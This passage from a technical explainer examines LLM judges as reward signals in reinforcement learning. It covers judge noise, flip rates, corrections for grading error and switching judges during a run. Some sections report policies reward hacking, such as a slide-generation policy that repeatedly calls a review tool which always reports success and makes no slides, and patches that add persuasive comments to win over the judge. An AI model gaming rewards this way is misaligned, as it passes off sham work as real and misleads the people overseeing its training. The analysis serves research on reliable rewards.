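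Tool results can also vary. A flaky test may give different results from run to run, and a slow command may time out only when the machine is busy. The judge then receives different input partway through, so it may reach a different verdict even if its own computation is repeatable. But tools may also reduce variation, because a decisive check can settle a question that a judge would answer inconsistently from reading the code alone. Zhao and colleagues' judges worked only from the prompt, so their flip rates do not show whether tools add more variation than they remove.

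### Measuring the variation on one patch

Suppose a judge grades the sprawling patch ten times. It fails the patch seven times and passes it three times on the criterion "Avoids changing behaviour outside the parser", and its other verdicts never change. Under the rubric from the earlier example, the patch scores 0.69 seven times and 1.00 three times.

To extend the flip rate from two readings to many, Ayyagari compares every pair. If *a* of *n* readings pass the patch,

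flip rate = a(n − a) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The fraction is the number of pairs that disagree divided by the total number of pairs, which here is 3 × 7 / 45, or 47%.

The within-item standard deviation measures how far the rewards for one patch spread around their own mean:

within-item standard deviation = √(sum of (reward − mean reward)² / n)

The ten rewards have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If the judge had been just as inconsistent on "Documents the new behaviour", which has a weight of only 0.3, the flip rate would still be 47% but the standard deviation would be about 0.05. A team needs the flip rate to find unreliable criteria and the standard deviation to see how much their unreliability affects the reward.

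Judging one patch ten times gives only a rough estimate of how often the judge changes its verdict. A judge that departs from its usual verdict one time in ten will still return ten identical verdicts about 35% of the time. Teams therefore need to repeat the test on many patches, but the average flip rate can hide large differences between them. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average flip rate of 4.94% on one chat benchmark. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons, but its flip rate was about 40% on the remaining 12.5%.

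### Noise estimates from a slide-generation run

*Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) reports noise figures for a reward used in training. The figures do not describe the grading of code, because the policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to research topics and make business presentations.

The reward combined six scores with a total weight of 10. Three of them came from fixed rules or calculations and barely varied. A language model produced the other three: it rated the HTML, rated the appearance of the slides, and tried to work out the original brief from the finished deck. These had weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Kumar and Arunachalam put the noise of each model-based score at about 0.10, as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe no experiment in which they scored the same deck repeatedly, so this is best read as an assumption. They then calculated the noise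 in the combined reward:

combined noise = 0.10 × √(1.5² + 1.5² + 2²) / 10 ≈ 0.03

The combined noise is about a third of the noise in any one model-based score, although the paper calls it an order of magnitude smaller. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If all three scores were off in the same direction at once, perhaps because the same model produced them, the combined noise would be 0.05.

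Most of the reduction comes from giving half the weight to scores that hardly vary. A coding reward that relied on a judge for every criterion would not get this benefit. Even 0.03 could matter in this run because each group contained only two rollouts. With two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1, so noise could determine which of two almost equally good decks training reinforced.

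### Changing the input is a different test

Flip rates and within-item standard deviations measure how much a judge's verdicts vary when the input is identical. Reordering the criteria or rewording the prompt changes the input, so a different verdict then shows sensitivity to presentation rather than nondeterminism.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured repeat variation and sensitivity to presentation separately, using travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. They scored each plan five times unchanged and also scored 55 versions with the same content but different wording, order or formatting, all at temperature zero. Gemini-3-Flash gave an unchanged plan exactly the same score every time, but its scores varied across the altered versions, which a repeat test alone would have missed. The variance reached 1.72 for one class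 of plans, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

A written rubric helped only in some cases. For plans serving eight people, scoring against fixed criteria with fixed weights reduced the variance from 1.57 to 0.82, while a checklist of yes-or-no items raised it to 2.22. For plans serving two people, the rubric did slightly worse than asking for a single overall score.

Judges of code are also sensitive to the order in which they see the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the better answer to code-generation tasks 61% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came second. If the grading software shuffles the patches before each call, this sensitivity will look like random variation. Keeping the order fixed makes the scores more repeatable, but it favors the same position every time.

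### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

Low variation in a judge's scores doesn't show that the scores are accurate. A judge that passes every patch has a flip rate and a within-item standard deviation of zero, but it can't tell good patches from bad ones.

In one test on code, Zhao and colleagues told the judge that the first assistant had a confident, constructive tone and the second a hesitant one, without changing either answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's flip rate on code generation fell from 41% to 14%, but only because the judge was following the note instead of the code. It now chose the correct answer 93% of the time when that answer came first and 8% when it came second, so its accuracy averaged over both orders was close to chance.

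In the slide-generation run, the policy learned to exploit a faulty bonus that contained no noise. It earned 0.01 whenever it used a tool successfully, and the tool for reviewing the deck always reported success. By step 1,000, the policy called that tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the small groups and the lack of a penalty for moving far from the original model.

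### What each remedy costs

The easiest precaution is to pin a hosted judge by requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name. This prevents the provider from silently replacing the model for as long as that version remains available. The judge can still give inconsistent results, as Ayyagari's judges did while their reported versions stayed constant.

A team that hosts its own judge controls the model files, hardware and software, but it must pay for the machines and can use only models whose weights it has. Thinking Machines warns that common open-source inference software gives inconsistent output at temperature zero even on a private server, because batch sizes still vary.

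A fixed random seed makes the software repeat the same sequence of random draws, with almost no overhead where the team controls the server. But if batching shifts the probabilities slightly, the same draw can still select a different token. Fixing the seed also doesn't make the resulting verdict correct. With the sprawling patch, about three seeds in ten would give the lenient reading.

Batch-invariant computation removes the variation caused by batching but slows the judge down. In Thinking Machines' test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. Judging made up 12.7% of the cost of Xiaomi's larger run. If all of that cost were inference and the same slowdown applied, the whole run would cost about 8% more. Changing the GPU or software version during a run could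 still change the scores. The method also doesn't control which files and test results an agentic judge sees.

Caching avoids the second judgment. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the exact content, and stores the score under it. When identical content comes back, the software returns the stored score. Kumar and Arunachalam cached slide scores this way, which suited their reward because it measured the change in the deck's quality after each action. Without the cache, an action that changed nothing could have earned or lost reward because the judge scored the same slides differently.

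Caching scores takes few resources and saves judging time, but it makes the first score permanent. If the first reading of the sprawling patch is one of the lenient ones, the patch gets 1.00 every time it appears. A cache also doesn't help with near-identical patches, since changing a single comment produces a new hash and a new judgment. Long coding rollouts seldom match exactly, so the cache would rarely apply. The hash must cover the judge version, prompt and rubric as well as the patch, or the cache will keep returning old scores after the team changes the grader.

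Caching also interferes with measurement. A team that leaves its cache on while testing the judge will record a flip rate of zero. A provider's cache could also lower the measured rate, and Ayyagari treats the published flip rates as lower bounds because some repeated requests may have received stored answers. Adding a meaningless unique string to each request would prevent this but make the inputs slightly different.

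If an exact rule can define success, a team can use that rule instead of a judge, as Xiaomi did for its security tasks. Otherwise, it can have the judge score each patch several times and average the scores, which reduces random variation but multiplies the number of judge calls.

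## What does random grading error do to learning?

Random grading errors weaken the average training signal towards better rollouts and add noise to it. A judge that errs at random is equally likely to misgrade any good patch, so its mistakes favour no particular style of work. Training usually still improves the policy, but more slowly, and the errors affect some groups of rollouts far more than others.

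### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose the judge returns only pass or fail. Let *a* be its false-pass rate, the chance that it passes a bad rollout, and *b* its false-fail rate, the chance that it fails a good one. A good rollout then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a bad one earns a. The gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect judge gives a gap of 1. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the gap is 0.7. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, every average advantage shrinks to 70% of what it would be with a perfect judge. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average policy update shrinks by the same factor.

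Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the factor, because wrong verdicts also alter the spread of the rewards. It becomes

(1 − a − b) × (standard deviation of correct rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards)

With the same error rates, the remaining signal depends on how often the policy solves the task:

| Policy's true success rate | Signal left after subtracting the mean | Signal left after also dividing by the standard deviation |
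|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 8 in 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 15 in 16 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

When the policy almost always or almost never succeeds, correct rewards barely vary, so grading errors cause much of the observed spread. Dividing by that spread then shrinks the real differences along with the false ones.

If a and b add up to 1, as they do for a judge that flips a coin, the gap is zero and the policy learns nothing. If they add up to more than 1, bad rollouts get higher rewards on average than good ones, and training makes the policy worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reproduced this boundary in programming tasks with artificial grading errors. Its analysis predicts that, as long as the gap is positive, errors mainly change how long learning takes.

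A run with a limited number of steps can still finish with a lower score than it would with clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, gives results from those programming experiments. The policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, so the type of error mattered even at the same gap.

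Noise can also lower the success rate at which learning levels off. Many runs penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model, and learning levels off where this penalty balances the effect of the rewards. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards, so the balance comes sooner. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts with a 20% success rate and has a penalty weight of 1 settles at about 68% with clean rewards and 50% with a at 0.1 and b at 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, both figures exceed 99%, so the effect is serious only when the penalty is strong.

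Corrupted verifier results affected 6 to 7% of Kuaishou's samples. If the reversals were random, they would reduce the gap only to about 0.87, so random reversals alone probably do not explain Kuaishou's training crashes.

### Scores on a scale

Most rubric judges return a score with many possible values, and a small error can then put a rollout on the wrong side of its group's mean. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens. A rollout's observed distance from the mean is its true distance plus its own error minus the group's average error. In a group of G rollouts, the rollout's own error makes up one part in G of that average, so a little of it cancels. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a rollout whose true quality is one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

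Φ( (true spread / judge noise) / √(1 − 1/G) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The true spread is the standard deviation of quality within the group, and the judge noise is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one rollout.

Kumar and Arunachalam assumed judge noise of 0.10 for each model-based score in their slide-generation run. With that noise and eight rollouts whose true spread is 0.05, the ratio of spread to noise is 0.5. Dividing it by √(1 − 1/8), or about 0.94, gives 0.53, so the probability that training encourages this better-than-average rollout is Φ(0.53), or about 0.70. Training would discourage it about three times in ten.

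Averaging several independent judgments divides the noise by the square root of their number. Four judgments halve it to 0.05, which raises the probability to about 0.86. Rollouts closer to the mean need more:

| Judgments averaged | Remaining noise | Correct sign, one standard deviation above the mean | Correct sign, half a standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
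| 2 | 0.071 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Larger groups do not help with this. With 64 rollouts and one judgment each, the probability is 0.69, because a more accurate group mean does not reduce the error in the rollout's own score.

Noise matters most when the rollouts are similar. In the earlier date-parser group, the rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.34. Judge noise of 0.10 would almost never give the wrong sign to a rollout one standard deviation above the mean, but it would reverse the order of the focused and sprawling patches about 8% of the time. A team that uses a judge to separate patches that already pass the tests, as Xiaomi does, relies on it for these finer distinctions.

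A wrong sign in one group does little lasting damage by itself. If the errors average zero and the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the average advantage over many groups is correct. Also dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal, because grading noise increases the observed spread. In the group of eight, the true spread is 0.05 and the noise is 0.10, so the observed spread is about √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11. A rollout that deserves an advantage of 1 then gets about 0.45 on average, or about 0.71 with four judgments.

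Four judgments per rollout would add about 38% to the total cost of Xiaomi's larger run if judging costs rose in proportion to the number of calls. That may still be cheaper than averaging out the noise with extra coding rollouts.

A steadier score does not guarantee a better policy. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO on 6,000 travel-planning requests, using a different scoring method in each run. A fixed rubric gave steadier scores than a single overall score for larger groups of travellers, but training with the rubric raised group utility only from 6.17 to 6.31, while training with the overall score raised it to 6.50. Their method, which fixes each traveller's weight before scoring any plan, reached 7.07. But it changed what the reward measured as well as how much the scores varied, so the result doesn't show that stability alone caused the gain.

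### Errors in lopsided groups

A single wrong verdict does the most damage in a group where every rollout deserves the same reward. Suppose sixteen rollouts all fail a task but the judge passes one of them. With correct verdicts, every advantage would be zero. Now the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the falsely passed rollout gets

(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = √15 ≈ 3.87

The other fifteen each get −0.26. A true pass in a group with eight passes and eight fails would get an advantage of only 1, so the false pass is reinforced nearly four times as strongly. Without the division by the standard deviation, the difference is smaller, with advantages of 0.94 and 0.5.

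False fails cause the same trouble on easy tasks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. If sixteen correct rollouts each have a 5% chance of a false fail, the chance that all sixteen pass is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The other 56% of such groups have mixed rewards, so DAPO keeps them. The advantages in those groups come entirely from grading error, and a lone false fail gets an advantage of −3.87.

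These groups can make up much of a training update. If the policy always solves half of a batch's tasks and the other half produce truly mixed groups, then in about 36% of the groups that survive the filter, the reward differences come only from grading error. That share grows as the policy improves and there are more tasks it always solves.

The date-parser patch that passes by hiding the crash is a related problem, in which the verdict is right but the success owes little to skill. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, study successes by chance in mathematics and web search. They divide the success rate into two parts:

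success rate = r + (1 − r) × g

Let r be the chance of solving the problem by reasoning and g the chance of getting the right answer some other way. On a four-option question, g is about 1/4, so a policy that only guesses gets four of its sixteen attempts right on average. If it solves the problem by reasoning 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, its success rate is 32.5%, and less than a third of its successes come from reasoning. GRPO reinforces a lucky answer as strongly as a reasoned one in the same group, and reinforces a lucky answer most strongly when it is the group's only success.

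Guesses can also be correct on open-ended problems. Wang and colleagues found that 56% of about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection had answers from a small range, such as integers between −100 and 100. A program that always answered "2" would score 2.7%.

Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every successful rollout the same advantage, c, however rare success is. Each failed rollout gets −c multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures, so the advantages still sum to zero. With c at 1, a lone success among sixteen gets 1 instead of 3.87. On eight maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 36.6% with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from benchmarks with few possible answers, and the score on the open-ended MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

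SignBalance could make false fails more harmful. If the judge wrongly fails one of sixteen correct rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of −15 when c is 1, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. The experiments used rule-based checks of final answers and added no false verdicts, so they did not test this case.

### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments with deliberately reversed rewards give conflicting answers, partly because researchers reversed them in different ways. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. Both policies faced the same kind of error, so the error rate alone is not enough to predict the effect on a run.

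In another experiment, which used unit tests for code, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The calculations for lopsided groups suggest why. When every rollout in a group passes, reversing all the rewards leaves the advantages at zero, but reversing just one makes them nonzero. A judge that scores each rollout separately makes this second, more harmful kind of error.

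### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows the error rates, it can try to undo their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. The average corrected reward is then 1 for good rollouts and 0 for bad ones. For GRPO, the method also divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. Dividing by the observed standard deviation instead would cancel the correction.

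They first tested the method with artificial errors, mostly using Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows some of the accuracies on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Policy and task | a, b | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
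| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every row but rarely recovered the whole loss. At the same error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs lacked a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised a noisy baseline by about 6 points.

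El Mansouri and colleagues then used existing reward models as graders and estimated their error rates on 20% of the training problems. They made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct maths solutions and adding bugs to correct code. With Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model passed 53% of bad answers and failed 23% of good ones, so its pass rate was 24 points higher for good answers than for bad ones. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%.

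In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the offset a, so the correction just divides every advantage by 1 − a − b. If all tasks share one pair of error rates, this multiplies every advantage by the same number, much as a higher learning rate would. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about a similar correction, which brought maths results close to those with clean rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Tuning the learning rate might have achieved some of these gains without estimating the error rates.

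Chance may also account for part of the gains. El Mansouri and colleagues ran GRPO with corrected rewards but the ordinary divisor, which by their own argument leaves every advantage unchanged. This run should therefore have been equivalent to uncorrected GRPO, but on GSM8K with one reward model it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for uncorrected GRPO. The 3.7-point difference, which they interpret as evidence that the divisor needs adjusting too, is larger than four of the six gains that the full method achieved on GSM8K with real reward models.

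### Giving doubtful groups less weight

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, start from the damage that one error does in a lopsided group. They assume that false passes and false fails are equally likely, with probability p, and estimate the true success rate from the observed one:

estimated true success rate = (observed success rate − p) / (1 − 2p)

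Their method, S-GRPO, then multiplies all the group's advantages by a weight:

weight = (1 − 2p) × (estimated true standard deviation) / (observed standard deviation)

This weight minimises the expected squared error between the reweighted advantages and the true ones, and is largest for evenly split groups. It is zero when the observed success rate is no higher than p, because errors alone could then explain every success. With p at 0.1, if the grader wrongly passes one of sixteen failed attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of 0 instead of 3.87. A single correct pass would also get 0, so the policy learns nothing from its first success on a hard task.

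S-GRPO and the correction by El Mansouri and colleagues adjust advantages in opposite directions. Suppose two of sixteen rollouts pass and both error rates are 10%. Ordinary GRPO gives each pass an advantage of 2.6. S-GRPO lowers it to 1.1 because the passes are likely to be errors, whereas the correction raises it to about 5.4 to restore the strength that errors remove on average. The correction gets the average push right but adds scatter, while S-GRPO weakens the average push in order to reduce scatter.

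Shen and colleagues trained three small policies on 8,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts each. When they reversed 10% of individual rewards, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. At 20%, GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to improve. The comparison is too short to show whether GRPO would have recovered later.

Their main comparison added no artificial errors. The noise they meant was faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer, or sound reasoning that ends in a wrong one. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.0% with S-GRPO and 51.5% with GRPO under identical settings. Their headline gain of 2.5 points is over a published Dr. GRPO result, which they did not rerun. They tried several values of p and kept those that gave the best final scores, 0.10 for the 7B policy and 0.15 for the smaller ones, so p is not a measured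 error rate.

### When the error depends on the patch

Both methods assume that every bad rollout has the same chance of a false pass. A judge that trusts confident comments breaks this assumption. Suppose half of the policy's patches are focused and half are sprawling, and half of the sprawling ones carry a comment claiming that the fix requires the extra edits. The judge passes 90% of the focused patches, 80% of the sprawling ones with a comment and 20% of those without. Its average false-pass rate is 0.5 and its false-fail rate is 0.1, leaving a gap of 0.4. The table gives the average advantages after subtracting the mean:

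| Patch | With a perfect judge | With this judge | After correcting for a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sprawling, with a comment | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sprawling, without a comment | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

The judge gives commented sprawling patches a positive advantage, and the correction makes it two and a half times larger. The corrected average for all sprawling patches is −0.50, the correct value, but only because opposite errors for commented and uncommented patches cancel. S-GRPO would not fix the sign either, because it multiplies every advantage in a group by the same nonnegative weight.

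The error rates also change as the policy learns. If training leads the policy to add the comment to every sprawling patch, the false-pass rate rises to 0.8 and the gap falls to 0.1, so the rates the team measured at the start no longer hold. El Mansouri and colleagues' artificial bugs would reveal this weakness in advance only if some of them came with persuasive comments.

Error that is independent of the response therefore mostly slows learning, while error correlated with the response's features can redirect it. Egashira and colleagues compared the two in controlled arithmetic tasks. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed its final level. A grader that passed every answer containing the word "Certainly" kept the policy at a lower level, and one that passed every answer containing "python" reduced its true accuracy almost to zero. The overall error rate did not predict the damage.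 In one test, a grader that wrongly accepted a narrower range of answers on only one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted a wider range on both sides.

Correlated errors redirect the policy only if it can produce the feature that earns the undeserved reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined Python tasks whose weak tests consistently accept certain incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the leak raised training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points, and that the false passes did not increase over 800 steps.

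Repeated judging removes only the part of the error that changes between readings. A score can be written as

score = true quality + judge's average error on this patch + random deviation

Averaging repeated readings shrinks a judge's random deviation but leaves its average error intact. Suppose two judges each fail 5% of good patches. The first is equally likely to fail any good patch on any reading, while the second always fails the same 5% and always passes the rest. Each will make 56% of groups of sixteen correct rollouts look mixed, provided the patches the second judge fails turn up at random. If the team takes the majority of three readings, that figure falls to 11% for the first judge and stays at 56% for the second. The flip rate on good patches would distinguish the two judges, since it is 9.5% for the first and zero for the second.

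Real judges make both kinds of error. If half the variance of the 0.10 noise in the earlier example came from a fixed error on each patch, averaging four judgments would raise the chance of a correct sign from 0.70 to only 0.75, and more repetitions could not raise it above 0.78.

Zheng and colleagues saw a fixed error of this type in a travel plan for three people. Gemini-3-Flash raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5 when they changed only the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Regrading either version would have returned the same score each time. Averaging scores over several orderings would reduce this error, but a team has to know which feature to vary.

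Different judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use several of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent ones. Correcting a shared error takes evidence from outside the judges, such as human labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking a sample of responses for correctness during training and using the results to adjust the updates. In its simplified learning problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct responses.

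## What happens when the judge is replaced during a run?

Replacing the judge changes the reward for every rollout that follows. If the new judge is stricter or more lenient by the same amount on everything, the change has no effect under GRPO, as long as the same judge scores every rollout in a group. If the new judge ranks rollouts differently, training starts to favour different work. If different judges score rollouts in the same group, training can favour some of them only because of which judge scored them.

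None of the studies described below replaces the judge partway through a coding run and compares the result with a run that kept the old one. Xiaomi's move from Claude Opus 5 to an in-house grader doesn't provide that comparison either. Researchers have measured how scores change when a new judge rescores old material, and how policies differ when they are trained in separate runs with different judges. Most of this work is outside coding.

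### Stricter, compressed or reordered scores

Suppose the new judge turns every old score *r* into

new score = a × r + b

The constant *b* makes the judge stricter or more lenient, and *a*, which is positive, stretches or compresses its scale. The group mean changes in the same way, so

new score − new mean = a × (r − old mean)

The shift *b* cancels. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is *a* times its old value, *a* cancels too. A change in ranking doesn't cancel, because multiplying by a positive *a* and adding *b* can't reverse the order of two scores.

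The table applies three imaginary new judges to the date-parser group. The patches are in the same order as before: focused, sprawling, hiding the crash, and failing the tests.

| Judge | Scores | Group mean | Focused and sprawling, minus the mean | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1.18, 0.59 |
| 0.1 more lenient | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1.18, 0.59 |
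| Half the scale | 0.45, 0.35, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1.18, 0.59 |
| Top two reversed | 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.59, 1.18 |

Only the judge in the last row makes training favour a different patch, but it leaves the group mean unchanged. A team watching the average reward would therefore miss this harmful change, though it would see a jump after the harmless change in the second row.

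A uniform shift in the judge's scores may become uneven once the grader combines them with the test results. Xiaomi's reward for some tasks multiplies the two. If three of four patches pass the tests, a judge that is 0.1 stricter lowers the reward of each passing patch by 0.1 and leaves the failed patch at zero, so the mean falls by 0.075. Before division by the group's standard deviation, each passing patch's advantage falls by 0.025 and the failed patch's rises by 0.075, which slightly weakens the incentive to pass the tests.

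### How judges change between versions

Real replacements mix these changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models by having them score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The study involved no training. The table gives the average score change, in standard deviations, and the share of the top-ranked 30% of proposals that changed. The last column shows how far that turnover exceeded the turnover between two scorings by the same version.

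| Update | Average change | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond repeat scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

A newer judge can be stricter on some work and more lenient on other work, so the average score may change little even when individual scores change a lot. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals, as rated by human reviewers, but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A stretched scale explains little of this pattern, because the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between the two judges' scores.

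The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If each rollout independently had a 93% chance of getting that score, 56% of groups of eight would have identical scores and provide no training signal. The judge's explanations did not reveal the fault, because they were still specific to each proposal and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, which suggests that a prompt developed for one judge may not suit its successor.

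Zhang and Yang also tested the Mistral update on 48 code-review items, where the new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but its scores still distinguished between items. The update was therefore close to harmless for GRPO on code review, though it would have ruined the reward in another domain, so a team needs to test a new judge on the kind of rollouts it trains on.

Another audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), compared judges by their accuracy against human labels. It tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three sets of paired chat answers, it compared each judge with the next in its series, making 18 comparisons in total. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a significant change, both between the smallest and second-smallest Qwen3 models.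 On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the larger of these two models was 61.7% accurate, compared with 46.3% for the smaller. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it.

This result doesn't mean that a team can swap MiniMax releases freely. Two judges that are each correct on about 80% of pairs could disagree on as many as 40% of them if they err on different pairs. Yang and colleagues mainly report the difference in accuracy, but the rate of disagreement matters more here because training responds to individual verdicts.

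### Where a uniform shift does not cancel

In PPO, the method Kuaishou used, the critic keeps predicting the old judge's scores until it adapts. Suppose it predicts 0.70 for a task and the new judge scores 0.1 lower. A rollout that the old judge would have scored 0.75 now gets 0.65, so its advantage is −0.05 instead of +0.05. If the critic closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, the advantage has the wrong sign for the first seven steps. Implementations that also recentre advantages across each training batch would remove most of this error if the shift were the same for every task.

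Fixed thresholds create a different problem because a uniform shift in scores can change which patches pass. If the grader passes any patch that scores at least 0.65, the focused and sprawling patches both pass under the old judge, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A judge that is 0.1 stricter gives them 0.8 and 0.6, so only the focused patch passes. After subtracting the group mean, the sprawling patch's advantage falls from +0.50 to −0.25, even though both judges rank the patches in the same order. Tier rules like Xiaomi's have the same problem.

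Thresholds can also discard useful information before any judge is replaced. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to avoid harmful answers using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Some runs based the reward on the probability itself, and others on whether it was below 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts with the cut-off, compared with 70 to 75% with the probability. A reward with so few distinct values depends heavily on which side of the cut-off the judge's scores fall on, and a new judge may move them across it.

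GRPO itself is affected by the mixed groups described earlier, in which the old judge scores the rollouts that finish first and the new judge scores the rest. Take eight equally good rollouts. The old judge scores four of them at 0.70, and the new judge, which is 0.1 stricter, scores the other four at 0.60. The group mean is 0.65. The first four therefore gain 0.05 over the mean and the others lose 0.05, for no difference in quality. More generally, if a share *p* of a group meets a judge that is stricter by *b*,

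advantage of rollouts scored by the old judge = + p × b

advantage of rollouts scored by the new judge = − (1 − p) × b

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem much worse because it removes the size of the shift between judges. The standard deviation of this group is 0.05, so the advantages become +1 and −1, the same as if half the rollouts had passed the tests and half had failed. A shift of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. If the stricter judge had scored only one of the eight rollouts, that rollout's advantage would be −2.65.

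These errors can depend on rollout length. Long rollouts finish last, so they are the most likely to be scored by the new judge. The update then discourages long rollouts if the new judge is stricter and rewards them if it is more lenient. If all requests switch to the new judge at once, the error affects only the groups that were incomplete at the time. It could last much longer if a provider moved traffic to a new version gradually, or if a team spread requests over servers running different versions.

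An alternative to rescoring the whole group with one judge is to compute a separate mean for the rollouts each judge scored, which takes less compute. But in a small group those means are noisy, and if a judge scored only one rollout, that rollout would get an advantage of zero. Using separate means would also erase any real difference in average quality between the two sets of rollouts.

### Policies trained under five different judges

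A change of judge can matter even when every group is scored consistently, because training with different judges produces different policies. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO in medicine and science, using the prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. They changed only the judge between runs, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, Qwen3-235B or gpt-oss-120b.

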